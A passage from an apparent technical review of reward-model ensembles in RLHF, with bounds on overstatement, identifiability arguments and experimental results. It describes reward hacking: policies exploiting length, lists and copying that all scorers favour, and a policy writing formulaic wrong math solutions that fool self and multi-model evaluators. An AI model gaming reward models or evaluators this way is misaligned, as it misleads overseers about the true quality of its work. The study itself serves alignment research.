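
The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the largest of $K$ positive terms with the sum of them all, and the third applies the sub-Gaussian assumption. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

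$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2},$$

which is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, so the bound follows. The responses need not be independent of each other.

A similar argument bounds the quality lost by choosing the response with the highest ensemble score instead of the truly best one. The chosen response scored at least as high as the best one, so its error must exceed the best one's error by at least the quality it lacks. The prompt constants cancel in this difference, which is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors, so the expected loss is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

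The table applies these results to 64 responses with $\sigma=1$. Its last two columns give exact values when quality is also normal with variance 1 and independent of the errors.

| Ensemble | $v$ | Bound on overstatement | Overstatement, normal case | Quality lost, normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 1 | 2.88 | 1.66 | 0.69 |
| Five independent scorers | 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Five scorers, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.6 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
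| Unlimited scorers, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.5 | 2.04 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

Five independent scorers cut the bound by more than half, but five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 cut it by less than a quarter. At that correlation, going from five scorers to ten lowers the bound only from 2.23 to 2.14, and no number of scorers takes it below the 2.04 in the last row. Lowering the correlation to 0.25 brings the bound for five scorers down to 1.82. Making the scorers' errors less alike therefore helps more here than adding scorers, if a developer knows how to do it.

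Because $v$ multiplies $\log K$, an ensemble choosing among $64^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ responses has the same bound as one scorer choosing among 64. That is about a billion responses for five independent scorers, 1,024 for five scorers with a correlation of 0.5, and 4,096 for an unlimited number of scorers at that correlation.

### How loose the bound is

The exact values in the table are much lower than the bounds, partly because $\sqrt{2\log K}$ overestimates the largest of a few normal errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a preprint by Hu and Tang (2026), gives the expected maximum of standard normal variables as 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16, while the approximation gives 1.67 and 2.35. The gap shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, according to the classical result given in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

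The other reason is that the winner needn't be the response with the largest error, because it can also win on quality. Hu and Tang's formula takes this into account. In the notation used here, with a quality variance of 1 and $\kappa_K$ for the expected maximum of $K$ standard normals, the winner's overstatement is

$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{1+v}}\;\kappa_K,$$

and $\kappa_{64}$ is about 2.34. Hu and Tang also include a shared error, but theirs is common to all the candidates, so it never affects which one wins. The harmful kind is common to all the scorers and differs between candidates.

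Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and search, with 50,000 prompts for each. The average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the average quality loss was at most 12% of its bound. The simulated errors came from the normal distribution that the theory assumes, so the test checks the algebra and the code, not the behaviour of real reward models. They also scored responses from a small language model with two real reward models, and measured the errors against a stronger reward model. With 32 responses per prompt, the largest error averaged 1.02, while the formula gave 2.20. The bounds are better for comparing ensembles than for predicting how badly a particular one will fail.

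### Disagreement measures only the members' own errors

Subtract the ensemble mean from one member's score, and both the quality and the shared error drop out:

$$r_j - \bar r = (b_j-\bar b) + (u_j-\bar u).$$

If the members have the same constant for the prompt, the expected variance of their scores is

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u) = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

For five members with $\sigma=1$ and independent errors, the disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance of the mean score is 0.2. At an error correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.08 and the error variance rises to 0.92, so the ensemble appears more certain even though averaging has reduced the error less.

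The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$, so anyone who knew $\sigma^2$ could calculate the mean's error variance from the disagreement. But $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of a single member, and measuring it takes knowledge of true quality. A related identity holds for every individual response, without any assumption about the errors:

$$(\bar r-q)^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-q)^2 - s^2.$$

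*Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) uses this error–ambiguity decomposition to justify averaging the scores that several language models give each other's answers. Disagreement is the amount by which averaging improves on a typical member's squared error. It doesn't measure how large that error was, so a penalty for disagreement can't lower the reward for an error that all the members share.

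If all the errors are normal, disagreement is a poor sign even of the members' own errors. The mean of several equally variable normal errors is independent of their spread, so picking the response with the highest mean score out of 64 does not change the expected disagreement. With five members at a correlation of 0.5, the chosen response is overrated by 1.11 on average, and five sixths of that comes from the shared error. The expected disagreement on it is 0.4, the same as on a randomly chosen response. In this model, penalising disagreement only adds noise to the choice. A penalty can help when the errors are lopsided, for example when one member occasionally overrates a response by a wide margin and the others don't.

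### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Could a cleverer statistic find the shared error, perhaps with more members or more responses? Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Now suppose that the true quality is $q+h$ instead of $q$, and that the shared error is $c-h$ instead of $c$. Every member's score becomes

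$$(q+h) + b_j + (c-h) + u_j = q + b_j + c + u_j,$$

which is the score it had before. The average error is still zero. Since all the scores are identical in the two cases, anything a developer computes from them is identical too, including the disagreement and every correlation between members.

Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, and all five ensemble members give the first a 3 and the second a 1. The first response may be 2 points better. Both may instead have a quality of 2, with every member overrating the first by one point and underrating the second by one. The second could even be better, with a quality of 3 to the first's 1. The scores are consistent with all three possibilities, and adding a thousand members that score the same way would not help distinguish between them.

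Identifying an error that all members of an ensemble share requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers. A strong assumption about how the errors arise can replace that evidence, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as the assumption. Outside measures also have their own errors, and noise in a single measure is indistinguishable from an error that all the members share.

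Reliable guarantees also require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the overstatement using 80 school mathematics problems with checkable answers. In all 855 settings, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful limit would require around 100,000 pairs of responses.

### A convergence theorem and its main assumption

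*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a May 2026 preprint by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It proves that with enough reward models, optimizing against their mean becomes as good as optimizing against the gold reward.

The theorem concerns the policy that exactly maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. For a reward $r$, this policy is

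$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Let $r^*$ be the gold reward and $R_J$ the mean of $J$ reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues first show that

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{R_J}}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[r^*]\Big| \le C_\beta\;\mathrm{sd}(r^*)\;\|R_J-r^*\|,$$

where the last factor is the root-mean-square error of $R_J$ over the starting model's responses. They then show that averaging divides the expected squared error by $J$. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt J$, so four times as many reward models halve the limit on it.

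The second step assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, and that the mean of this distribution equals the gold reward for every response. The first part is plausible for models that differ only in their random seed. The second part rules out shared errors. If every training run on some set of comparisons learns to prefer long answers, the average over infinitely many runs prefers them too. With a shared error $c$, the expected squared error is

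$$\mathbb{E}\,\|R_J-r^*\|^2 = \|c\|^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2}{J},$$

and only the second term shrinks. The policy then converges to the one that is optimal for $r^*+c$, the gold reward plus the bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations and leave systematic bias to future work. The two preprints are therefore compatible: the theorem covers the case where $\rho$ is zero.

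Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 10 points to every refusal's score then leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so the preference data can't determine how refusals should score against answers. The gap between the two in each reward model depends on its pretrained model and the details of its training, and there is no reason to expect the average gap to be close to the right value.

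Even without bias, the theorem guarantees little in practice. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the paper's general formula gives the constant $C_\beta = e^{2/\beta}/\beta$. This is about 7 for $\beta=1$ and about 5 billion for $\beta=0.1$, whereas two policies' average gold rewards can differ by at most 2. The paper's experiments don't include an ensemble, so they don't test the rate.

### What changes when the policy is trained

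In best-of-n, the responses come from a fixed policy. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react to earlier scores, such as repeatedly rewriting the best response so far. The extended bound requires that, given everything earlier in the search, the next response's error still averages zero and satisfies the same sub-Gaussian limit. Training against the ensemble can easily break this condition. Once an update has made overrated responses more likely, the average error is positive even before the highest-scoring response is selected. Afrin and Shihab state that their result doesn't cover this case.

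A bound based on KL divergence gets further. Mroueh and Nitsure (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, show that if a reward is sub-Gaussian under the starting model, no policy can raise its average by more than a square root of the KL divergence. Applied to the ensemble's error instead of the reward, the same inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar e] \le \sqrt{2v\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})}.$$

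For best-of-n with 64 responses, the KL divergence is at most about 3.2, and the limit for five members with a correlation of 0.5 is 1.95. For a trained policy with a KL divergence of 50, the limit for the same five members is 7.7, and unlimited members would lower it only to 7.1.

In theory, this inequality covers trained policies, but $v$ then has to describe extremely rare responses. A policy with a KL divergence of 50 can put all its probability on responses that the starting model would produce about twice in $10^{22}$ attempts, so developers can't measure the members' errors on those responses by sampling from the starting model. The correlation can also change, because members whose errors look fairly independent on ordinary responses may all extrapolate in the same direction on strange ones.

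The sub-Gaussian assumption matters most in these tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards at almost no KL divergence while being no better than the starting model. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces a response that the reward model greatly overrates. Averaging is a weak defence because a large sum of independent heavy-tailed errors usually comes from one extreme term. If one of five members overrates a response by 1,000 points, that error alone raises the mean by 200.

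Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, though its scores for random tokens were less clear-cut. However, their reassuring results for light-tailed errors require errors to be independent of quality, and the researchers doubt that real errors are.

The normal model used for the worked numbers makes the same independence assumption, and it keeps the error variance fixed however strong the search is. Under those conditions true quality never falls, so the model can't explain the decline in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured.

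## What have ensembles gained in experiments?

The main experiments on reward-model ensembles date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. In nearly all of them, an ensemble gave better results than the average single reward model. The results differ on whether an ensemble also stops overoptimization and on which aggregation rule works best.

### Ensembles trained on synthetic labels

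Coste and colleagues followed the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, but with openly available models. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. They used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, written by a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They then trained ensembles of five proxy reward models on these labels, at three model sizes (7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters). They also made a noisy version of the data by reversing a random 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at least that often. Every member of an ensemble trained on the same reversed labels.

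The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. Generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of GPU time, so going further would have required a lot of compute.

With the 44-million-parameter models, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average single model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. (The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 70%.) These percentages may exaggerate the difference, because noise lowers the single models' scores and the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of a lower score. Win rates, which compare gold scores prompt by prompt, barely differed. The uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat single models on 57.2% of prompts with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones.

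Coste and colleagues also claim in their abstract that conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimization. In best-of-n with noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the uncertainty-weighted rule. The runs with clean labels are a weak test of the claim, because without noise they found overoptimization hard to observe in the range of $n$ they could run.

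In PPO without a KL penalty, no aggregation rule fully prevented the gold score from declining, though the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted rule reduced the decline. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the remaining decline without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then ended with a clearly lower gold score. The ensemble's practical benefit in PPO was therefore to allow a much weaker penalty. However, in their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues chose each method's penalty by its final performance, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

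The table gives the ensembles' win rates against single reward models of the same size, in percent, with noisy labels.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, uncertainty-weighted | PPO, mean | PPO, uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The advantage didn't shrink as the reward models grew. But with the smallest models, PPO against the ensemble's mean reward was no better than PPO against a single model.

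The members' disagreement suggests why. In the noisy PPO runs, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean had apparently found responses that some members overrated and others didn't, which is the kind of error that a disagreement penalty can catch.

Picking the member with the lowest validation loss instead of combining all five wouldn't have worked, because the model with the highest loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Adding a fourth member to an ensemble of three brought a noticeable gain, but adding a fifth usually brought very little.

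A better gold score didn't always mean a more accurate answer. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a hub for a variety of airlines. The policies trained with the two conservative rules avoided this loop and named the right airport, but they said it was 43 and 70 miles away, when it is less than 20 miles from the city centre.

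### Human preferences and two kinds of ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and compared finetune ensembles with pretrain ensembles on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), writing a digital assistant's next reply (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that agree with their source (XSum/NLI). The evaluator was T5-XXL, a reward model larger than any ensemble member but trained on the same data.

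On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their scores diverged once one of them had chosen among many responses. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, it scored the winners 2.21 points higher on average than unselected summaries. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models with the same pretraining but a different finetuning seed, and 1.68 points when scored by models with a different pretraining seed.

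The gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretrained base, and 76% as large when scored by models with a different base. Both figures include real quality and errors that all the models share. The 13-point gap between them probably comes mostly from errors that models inherit from a common pretrained base, which a finetune ensemble can't average away. The gap was about as large for the smallest models.

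The next table shows how this affected best-of-n. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the evaluator scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy. The ensembles averaged the scores of five members, and best-of-n chose from 64 responses per prompt on TL;DR and 32 on Helpfulness.

| Task and size of each reward model | Average single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
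|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Both kinds of ensemble beat the average single model in every row of the results table, and the pretrain ensemble always did best. On TL;DR at the largest size, single models lost 14.7% of comparisons and the pretrain ensemble lost 10%, about a third fewer. The finetune ensemble improved on single models by less than half as much.

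The same results allow a rough comparison between ensembles and larger single reward models. Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) did about as well as one model of 3 billion on TL;DR (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on Helpfulness (79.2% against 77.9%). Five models of 220 million (1.1 billion in total) did worse than one of 770 million on both tasks, by 7 points on TL;DR. An ensemble therefore offers little advantage to a developer who could use a larger pretrained model instead. It is more useful when no larger model is available, or as an addition to the largest one.

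The evaluator had been trained on the same preference data, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM-2-Large, a general language model, to compare the responses. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, PaLM-2-Large also rated the responses chosen by ensembles significantly higher than those chosen by single models on both tasks. Its ratings of the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on Helpfulness.

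### When the evaluator's score still fell

In the reinforcement learning runs, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a new policy for 20,000 steps at each weight of the KL penalty. With a strong penalty, it hardly mattered whether the reward model was single or ensembled. On Helpfulness with a weight of 0.3, policies trained with single models and with both kinds of ensemble all got an evaluator score of about 0.76 at the largest size. Differences appeared as the penalty weakened.

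The table shows how the evaluator's score changed when they weakened it, from 0.05 to 0.025 on Helpfulness and from 0.03 to 0.01 on TL;DR. The ensembles again used the mean.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 1.03 → −0.35 | 1.50 → 0.04 | 1.75 → 1.22 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 1.83 → 1.51 | 2.09 → 2.20 | 2.10 → 2.29 |
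| TL;DR, 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

A falling score is a sign of overoptimization. Scores fell with single models of every size. Even with the 3-billion-parameter models, the Helpfulness score fell from 2.32 to 2.25 when the penalty was lowered to 0.01. Scores also fell with finetune ensembles in several settings. With pretrain ensembles they fell only at 220 million parameters, and there the ensemble made the drop smaller.

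Subtracting the standard deviation, a more cautious rule, did not reliably prevent the fall. For the finetune ensemble of 770-million-parameter models on TL;DR, it turned the fall into a small rise, from 1.53 to 1.58. For the pretrain ensemble of the smallest models on Helpfulness, the fall was much larger with this rule (1.70 to 0.64) than without it (1.75 to 1.22).

On XSum/NLI, ensembles helped only a little, and the two kinds did about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that very short summaries are an easy way to exploit the factuality reward, and that every ensemble member gives them high scores.

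### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles can effectively counter overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, because Coste and colleagues' PPO runs still overoptimized until they added a KL penalty. But Eisenstein and colleagues used a KL penalty in every run and still found declines, and they describe their results on real data as more negative.

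Neither the kind of ensemble nor the use of small reward models can explain this. Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles, which are less diverse, so that choice should have made their results worse. Their reward models also included some much smaller than 220 million parameters.

The source of the labels is a better candidate. Eisenstein and colleagues name human labels as one of the differences between the papers, but they don't spell out why it would matter. The following explanation is an inference. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and someone then reverses a random quarter of the labels. A now wins with probability

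$$p' = 0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p.$$

This is above one half exactly when $p$ is. Random reversals weaken the preference without changing its direction, so they contain no false rule for the reward models to learn. The models learn largely accidental patterns from the reversals in a limited sample, and these patterns can depend on the order of the examples and the starting weights. When they do, they mainly produce errors specific to each member, which averaging reduces.

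A human bias towards length, by contrast, changes comparisons only in favour of the longer answer, so it becomes part of the shared error.

A measurement by Coste and colleagues supports the first half of this account. The five members' scores disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy, even though all five had trained on identical labels. The noise had therefore produced errors that differed between members.

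This explanation can't be complete, however. In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues relabelled all the preference data with a gold model and added no noise, but a policy trained on the mean of their ensemble still overoptimized badly. Ensemble members with the same backbone and data can make the same errors even when the labels have no bias relative to the evaluator. Neither of the two main papers varied only the source of the labels, so neither tests the explanation directly.

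Training length may also have contributed. Coste and colleagues recorded the gold score and KL divergence throughout a single run, normally of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty weight, and noted that a policy partway through a run may not yet be the highest-scoring one possible at its KL divergence. Any scorer looks safer when the policy has had less time to find exploits. However, when Coste and colleagues extended one noisy setting to 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty, the gold scores for ensembles stayed close to their peak.

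### Cheaper ensembles and merged models

Experiments on designs that need less compute mostly test whether they keep the benefit of several complete reward models. Ahmed and colleagues compared three linear heads on a shared backbone with a single reward model and with three separate ones, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. After 15 epochs of PPO, the policy trained on the single model had overoptimized. The policy trained on the three heads avoided most of this and reached a gold score similar to that of the policy trained on three separate models. This is encouraging for a design that needs so little extra compute, though the proxy and gold models both came from the OPT family of pretrained models.

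Zhai and colleagues compared an ensemble of five LoRA adapters with one fully finetuned reward model. With a backbone of about 350 million parameters, accuracy on the preference data hardly changed (69.7% against 69.4%). With Llama2-7B, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 71.0%, and to 72.0% when they added their diversity term.

For policy training, Zhai and colleagues kept the LoRA ensemble and compared runs with and without the disagreement penalty on the summarization task, with four seeds. The penalty removed the overoptimization that occurred with the mean alone. It also lowered the reward models' own scores, and they suggest that it discourages unfamiliar responses, both good and bad.

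Zhai and colleagues' full method also beat ordinary RLHF with a single reward model by a wide margin in both tasks. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ensemble contributed. In the question-answering task, the gold model had only 3 billion parameters but was used to judge reward models with 7 billion. Zhai and colleagues defend this choice by noting that the gold model was trained on more preference data.

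Fu and Xue ran the most direct comparison involving weight averaging and merged experts, using TinyLlama-1.1B as the backbone and human preference labels. Their baselines were one ordinary reward model, ensembles of four reward models with three aggregation rules, and a WARM model averaged from three reward models trained with different learning rates. The gold scores came from a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same preferences.

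The gold score rose early and then collapsed with the ordinary reward model. UMM-RM reached a higher peak and ended with a much higher score, though its score also fell after the peak. UMM-RM versions with four or six active experts generally scored above WARM and all three ensembles. This WARM model had fewer members than the ensembles, and its members varied only in learning rate, so the result is weak evidence about how a more diverse version would perform.

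Fu and Xue also used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to compare the final policies' answers. The table gives UMM-RM's results in percent.

| Opponent | Six active experts: win / tie / loss | Four active experts: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 36.4 / 42.3 / 21.3 | 30.6 / 45.5 / 23.9 |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0 / 60.4 / 17.6 | 11.8 / 71.1 / 17.1 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3 / 60.2 / 11.5 | 27.0 / 63.4 / 9.6 |
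| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 23.9 / 62.4 / 13.7 | 16.5 / 73.9 / 9.6 |

The method's lead over the plain mean is small with six active experts, and with four it falls behind. Merging may not explain the gain either, since with six active experts the gold score mostly rose throughout training under the unmerged network but peaked and then declined under the merged one.

The baselines also call for caution. The ordinary reward model chose the preferred answer in only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing, while an ensemble of four models that differed only in their seeds reached 55.0%. Averaging scores that slightly favour the wrong answer shouldn't produce an average that favours the right one, so the ordinary model may have had some problem besides being a single model.

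### An audit of every subset of five scorers

A larger ensemble can look better only because it contains a better model. To rule this out, Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible subsets of five scorers, from each scorer alone to the full set. A language model with 360 million parameters generated 32 solutions to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, the researchers used each subset to select the solution with the highest combined score. They assigned a quality of 1 to correct solutions and 0 to incorrect ones. They used 200 problems to fit the methods and estimate their errors, and kept the other 120 for the final test.

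The full set beat the average single scorer by 0.028 in selected quality, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.058. On 120 problems, a gain of 0.028 is between three and four more correct answers.

They also compared six ways of using the five scorers. The counts below follow from the reported shares.

| Method | Correct selections out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single scorer, chosen on other problems | 9 |
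| CARE, which estimates hidden influences shared by the scorers | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on how the scorers' errors vary together | 13 |

No method was reliably better than the mean, and three found just one more correct answer. The best single scorer found three fewer than the mean, but the interval for that difference also includes zero. The audit therefore shows that five scorers beat a typical single scorer, but not that they beat the best one.

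Ensembling had a clearer effect on the scores than on which solutions were chosen. The full ensemble overstated the selected solution by 0.107 less than single scorers did (interval 0.080 to 0.139). A separate test by Afrin and Shihab, with two small generators, showed the same pattern. Going from one scorer to four cut the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but cut the quality lost through bad choices by only 10% and 16%. That test used only one combination of four scorers, so the percentages may depend on which models were included.

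The 31-subset audit covers only one task and one very weak generator, which solved 3% of the problems in a typical attempt. In the final test, only 44 of the 120 problems had any correct solution to select, so a few lucky selections could change the order of the methods. No rule detectably beat the mean, but the intervals would also fit a real advantage of several percentage points.

Newer experiments haven't settled how well ensembles work at larger scale. In 2026, Fu and Xue used backbones of up to 1.5 billion parameters and called for tests on larger models. Afrin and Shihab say their findings don't establish anything about generators as large as those leading developers use. The largest ensemble members in all these experiments have about 7 billion parameters.

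### When a cautious rule helps

Taking the minimum reward and penalising disagreement worked best in the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues. In best-of-n experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues usually found that the mean did best or nearly best. At the largest model size on TL;DR, their pretrain ensemble won 90.0% of comparisons when it used the mean and 88.3% when it used the minimum. Fu and Xue's comparisons, judged by GPT-4.1 nano, also favour the mean, since UMM-RM with four active experts lost to the mean ensemble but beat the other two ensembles.

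One possible reason is that caution helps when the members' errors are large, as they are likely to be with small reward models or noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues' results with their smallest models fit this explanation. On TL;DR, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate of their pretrain ensemble from 72.1% to 73.1%, and the researchers suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem in that setting. With larger models and cleaner data, the members' errors shrink, and a cautious rule is more likely to reject a good response because one member underrated it.

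## When does one exploit satisfy every scorer?

An exploit satisfies every scorer when it raises all their scores, even if it raises some much more than others. Eisenstein and colleagues found such exploits in policies trained on a pretrain ensemble, and in a 2026 experiment, one worked on evaluators from several developers.

### Exploits that survived a pretrain ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues trained one policy on the mean of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models and others on its individual members. They tracked simple features of the outputs during training. On all three tasks, some features drifted far from their values in both the starting policy's outputs and the reward models' training data.

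On Helpfulness, the policies learned to write lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was roughly the same for preferred and rejected answers. So when only one of two answers was a list, annotators chose it about as often as they rejected it, and the reward models had no obvious preference for lists to copy. Yet after training, about half the answers were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. The reward models may have amplified a difference too small to show in the rounded figures, or associated lists with something annotators did like, such as covering several points.

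On TL;DR, summaries became twice as long under the ensemble. The annotators' preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and both were much shorter than the trained policy's. The longest passage that a summary shared with the original post also doubled in length, although the preference data only slightly favoured copying. The two changes may be connected, since a longer summary has room for longer copied passages.

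On XSum/NLI, where the reward measured only whether a summary agreed with its source, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers with the ensemble and with every member. Both summarization tasks started from the same pretrained policy model, T5-large, but summaries became longer with one reward and shorter with the other. The rewards are therefore a more likely cause of the difference in length than a general tendency of reinforcement learning.

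Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembling fails here because all members score these features as improvements. The evidence is weakest for lists, because two of the five members didn't produce them at the same rate. Those two may have rewarded lists less. If so, taking the minimum score might have limited the exploit, but the comparison tested only the mean.

### Why members agree far from their training data

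Ensembles often give useful uncertainty estimates when two options are hard to tell apart, but they underestimate uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues use this earlier finding to explain why some exploits survive ensembling. Training moves the policy's responses into regions where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong way, so disagreement between their scores gives little warning of the error.

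A simple example shows why a cautious aggregation rule may not help. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters, and that the extra text is worthless. For a response with $100L$ extra characters, the rules add

$$\text{mean: } L, \qquad \text{minimum: } 0.8L, \qquad \text{mean minus standard deviation: } 0.86L.$$

All three keep rising with length. The standard deviation across members also grows, but only in proportion to the reward, so subtracting it never cancels the gain. Subtracting half the variance gives $L-0.01L^2$, which starts to fall only after 5,000 extra characters. The policy can exploit length because every member rewards it, even though they reward it by different amounts.

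Eisenstein and colleagues also sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy at intervals during training and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them in the same order. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. This growing disagreement doesn't prove that the ensemble is resisting an exploit, because it can also occur while a shared exploit is spreading. Once all five summaries are long, their order depends on other features, so reward models can disagree about which long summary is best while all scoring long summaries above short ones.

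### Four evaluators and the same collapse

A natural next step is to use scorers from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried this with prompted language models instead of trained reward models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to solve GSM8K problems. The evaluator's prompt contained each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", but not the true answer. The reward was the log-probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

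At first the policy was its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the results of training on the true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise. The policy wrote formulaic solutions that repeated the final answer or presented it as the only logical conclusion.

In one example, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the correct answer is $3. The policy's solution gives 12 as the answer before doing any calculation. It then puts the order at $18 and calculates the missing amount as 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

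Rentschler and Roberts next averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen versions of Llama-3.2-3B (Meta), SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) and Mistral-Nemo (Mistral). The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still improved and then collapsed while the average reward kept climbing. They plot this collapse but don't state the final accuracy. They report that the policy had again found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly.

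The result is more striking because their average was a fairly cautious rule. The reward was

$$r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\log p_j(\text{Yes}).$$

If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is about −1.16, which corresponds to a probability of 0.31. Averaging the probabilities themselves would give 0.75. Raising the fourth evaluator's probability to 0.5 adds 0.98 to the reward, while raising the other three to certainty adds less than 0.01. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to find solutions that also worked on the fourth evaluator.

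This was not a strong panel, though. One evaluator was the policy itself, so its weights changed during training. Accuracy had already declined in an earlier experiment with SmolLM3 as the only evaluator. The training objective also had no KL penalty. The experiment shows that using models from four developers isn't enough by itself, but not how a panel of stronger evaluators would do.

### How correlated are language-model judges?

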